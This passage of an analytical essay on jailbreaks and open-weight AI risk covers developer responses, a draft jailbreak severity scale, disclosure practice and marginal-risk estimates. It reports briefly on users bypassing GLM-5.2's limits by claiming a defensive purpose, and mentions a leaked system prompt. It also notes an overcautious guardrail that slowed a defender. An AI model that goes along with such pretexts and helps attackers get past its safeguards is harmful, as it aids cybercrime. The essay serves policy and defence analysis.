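Others have drawn stronger conclusions. Andrew Ng (2026), in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, calls the case a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier and so increasing safety. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) describes fears that restrictive guardrails will drive American companies' customers to Chinese rivals. Ng campaigns for open models, and Hugging Face's business depends on them. Nobody has compared GLM-5.2's analysis with what a hosted model would have produced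 if it had accepted the log. Still, the case is good evidence that an overcautious guardrail can slow a defender in an emergency. A model permissive enough to accept the log would also help an attacker who asked for technical work without stating a criminal purpose.

### What hosted developers do with jailbreaks

When a developer that hosts its model learns of a jailbreak, it can train the model to refuse such prompts, or train a filter to recognise them. It can also look for customers who have already used the jailbreak. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customers' data for Fable 5, partly so that it can study and fix jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*.

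Public collections of jailbreaks are a convenient source of training examples for filters, but not the only one. Anthropic trained an earlier filter on artificial examples generated from written rules, one of which allows help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most dangerous chemical weapons. The filter cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. A developer can therefore build a strong filter without public jailbreaks, then use them to find attacks it fails to block.

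Many companies also offer bug bounties, which are payments for reporting security flaws. Kapoor and colleagues think such incentives can shift the balance somewhat in favour of defenders. Anthropic takes reports of possible Fable 5 jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and promises to start work on a response to the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms them.

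Some people prefer to announce their discoveries publicly. A well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots on X and said they showed Fable 5 giving useful answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems. Pliny also published Fable 5's supposed system prompt. Anthropic doesn't treat that as a security problem, since it publishes its system prompts itself.

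A private report gives the developer as much information as a public post, without giving it to attackers. But publication also lets other developers try the jailbreak on their own models and lets outsiders check whether a repair works. AISI was unable to check this for the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards. Publicity can also put pressure on a developer, though it did not lead DeepSeek to block the jailbreak that worked on both V3.2 and V4-Pro. Telling the developer first and publishing later, as Zou, Wei and their colleagues did in 2023, keeps most of these advantages.

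### Grading a jailbreak

A developer that receives many reports has to decide which to deal with first. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on the sum of four scores:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. If this score is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores would be.
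- Breadth: how many kinds of attack it helps with. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain it. A public jailbreak gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted person has reported in confidence, can score zero.

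Anthropic illustrates the first score with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have been serious. A jailbreak that leads a model to find it today would be CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw and attackers have other ways to find it.

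This way of scoring gives a developer a reason to point out what rival models can do. Anthropic defended itself this way when it found that less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. The argument may be correct, but outsiders should reproduce such comparisons before relying on them. As open-weight models improve, more jailbreaks of hosted models will score low, because attackers will be able to get the same help from a model they can download.

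Anthropic allows a reviewer to raise a jailbreak's level but not to lower it. One reason to raise it is that the developer can't fix the weakness soon. If the scale were used for open-weight models, that reason would apply to almost every jailbreak of a copy already downloaded.

### Who would receive a report about an open-weight model?

Someone who finds a jailbreak for GLM-5.2 could report it to Z.ai, but Z.ai controls only its own service and its future releases. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai and the consultancy Concordia AI published in November 2026, divides responsibility among developers, companies that adapt or run open-weight models, and the websites that distribute them. The table shows what each could do with a report.

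| Who receives the report | What they could do | What they could not do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Train the next version to resist the jailbreak and filter it on its own service | Repair downloaded copies |
| A company that runs the model for customers | Add a filter or switch to a repaired version | Protect copies run by anyone else |
| A website that distributes models | Warn downloaders, or remove altered versions | Stop a prompt that works on the ordinary version |
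| A person who runs the model privately | Install a repaired version | Make other people do the same |

The report would be most useful to a company that runs the model for others. Suppose a bank builds its customer assistant on GLM-5.2, and a customer finds a prompt that gets it to write phishing emails. The bank can block the prompt the same afternoon because it controls the program between the customer and the model. The block would not affect someone running the model on their own laptop.

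Tse and colleagues say the main remaining points of control are the websites that distribute models and the companies that run them. They suggest shared systems for warning others about risks and responding to incidents. But they cite research showing that developers' restrictions on how people may use a model often disappear when someone uploads an altered version. They leave open who is responsible when someone modifies a model to cause harm. Z.ai has an interest in the answer because it could be liable if responsibility fell on developers.

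### Talk, tests and damage

It is easy to find evidence that criminals discuss jailbreaks. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint said that in June 2026, within about a week of GLM-5.2's release, people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak it for hacking. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* describes screenshots in which some users got the model to explain how to bypass its own limits. Others said they only had to claim a defensive purpose. This is plausible, since GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's technical tasks that stated no malicious purpose.

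Criminals also sell one another malicious language models, jailbreak prompts and stolen access to hosted services. Roye Bass of the security company Halcyon told Axios that a criminal can now download GLM-5.2 and build a similar tool instead of buying one. But sellers' descriptions are poor evidence of what such services do. Kapoor and colleagues found dark web advertisements for tools that supposedly find software flaws automatically, but could not tell whether the tools used open models.

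Baker also said that much of the AI-written malware and attack code seen in real use isn't very good, and that few criminals have the skill to use AI on a large scale. Hughes and colleagues' study of criminal forums also suggests this.

Tests show what a model can do under favourable conditions. Kimi K3 once completed a simulated attack on a company network, but the testers had built the network to be vulnerable and gave the model a way in, as TechInformed explains. AISI's simulated networks of this kind also have no security staff trying to stop the attack, and a model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. Success in such a test is a reason to expect trouble, but it doesn't show that anyone has used the model to cause damage.

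In most confirmed attacks, the model was hosted or its type is unclear. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, a wiki page and therefore a weak source, describes one person who used two AI platforms against nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks. It also mentions a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a group linked to China used the company's Claude Code tool against around 30 targets. In August 2026, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This doesn't establish that the attackers used an open-weight model, because an agent is a program that directs a model, and an open-source agent can direct a hosted one.

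Hosted models may appear in more confirmed cases partly because their developers can see how customers use them. Nobody has the same view of a model running on a private computer. Investigators can still find evidence of misuse of open-weight models by recovering an attacker's files, as the security company Gambit did in the Mexican case. But confirmed cases probably undercount this misuse, by an unknown amount.

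The clearest documented harm from open models involves images rather than text. Kapoor and colleagues cite several real incidents of people using open image models to make sexual pictures of others without their consent. Someone can adapt such a model to depict a particular person and then share it with people who have no technical skill. Many of these models run on an ordinary laptop or even a phone.

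### Marginal risk

A harmful use of an open model doesn't by itself show that releasing the model made things worse, because the person might have done the same with another tool. The usual way to deal with this is to estimate the marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm if the model is released − expected harm if it is not.

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), experts have broadly agreed to judge openness by its marginal risk, which is how much it increases or decreases a risk compared with the alternatives. Suppose 20 break-ins a month would succeed with search engines, hosted models and existing hacking programs, and 23 would succeed after the release of a new open-weight model. The marginal risk is three break-ins a month, even if attackers used the new model in all 23. If defenders also used the model to prevent five, the total would fall to 18 and the marginal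 risk would be −2.

Kapoor and colleagues break their estimate of the risk that open models add into six steps. The first identifies the attackers and what they would do. The next two describe the risk and the defences that exist without open models. A model that describes a dangerous virus accurately may add little risk, for instance, if the same facts are on Wikipedia. The last three steps cover the evidence that open models add risk, how easy it is to defend against the added risk, and the assumptions behind the estimate. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six.

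Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two examples. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images made without consent. Open models made it easier to target a chosen person and had no reliable guardrails, although Photoshop had existed for decades and an earlier automated service had already produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women. They judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws automatically. Attackers already had programs for this, and they knew of no one who had succeeded with an open model.

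The low estimate, from February 2024, was based on the assumptions that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions are much less safe now.

### When open models approach the frontier

The risk a new open-weight model adds depends on what it is compared with. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build attacks on known flaws, Z.ai measured 54.4% for GLM-5.3, 32.2% for Kimi K3, 76.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 78.0% for Claude Mythos 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. GLM-5.3 scored 22.2 points higher than Kimi K3, the next-best open-weight model listed. It adds no new ability compared with Mythos 5, but only selected organisations can use Mythos 5, and GPT-5.6 Sol has filters and account bans. For a criminal who can't get past these restrictions,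 the gain from GLM-5.3 is closer to the full 22.2 points.

A weak open-weight model adds little to what people can already do, because they can download a better one. Tse and colleagues would therefore accept light checks for models well below the frontier, and require the most intensive testing for those that surpass the best hosted models. They also argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a hosted one. A skilled team can retrain an open-weight model to do more, remove its safeguards and share the result with people who couldn't have made these changes themselves.

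An attacker with a fixed budget could also make nearly twice as many attempts with GLM-5.2 as with Claude Opus 4.5, a hosted model that got about as far in an AISI network attack. One long attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5.

The benefits need the same comparison. eWeek reports that Z.ai lists 2,436 flaws its models have found in 269 open-source projects, and Axios reports that over 1,000 of these were of high or critical severity. Finding a flaw helps only if somebody repairs it, and Z.ai could have run these searches without releasing any weights. The list is good evidence that capable models help defenders, but weaker evidence that openness does. Hugging Face's private analysis of its log is a better example of a benefit that depended on a downloadable model.

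Defenders with access to the best hosted models can also find and repair flaws before open-weight models catch up. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind hosted ones in hacking, compared with six to ten months for models released in most of 2025. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 flaws and can repair 100 a month. With ten months' warning it can repair them all, but with four it still has 600 left when an equally capable open-weight model appears. AISI cautioned that open-weight models might not match the large jumps in ability that hosted models had made that spring. By October, about four months after the release of Mythos 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro had equalled it on three of AISI's simulated networks.
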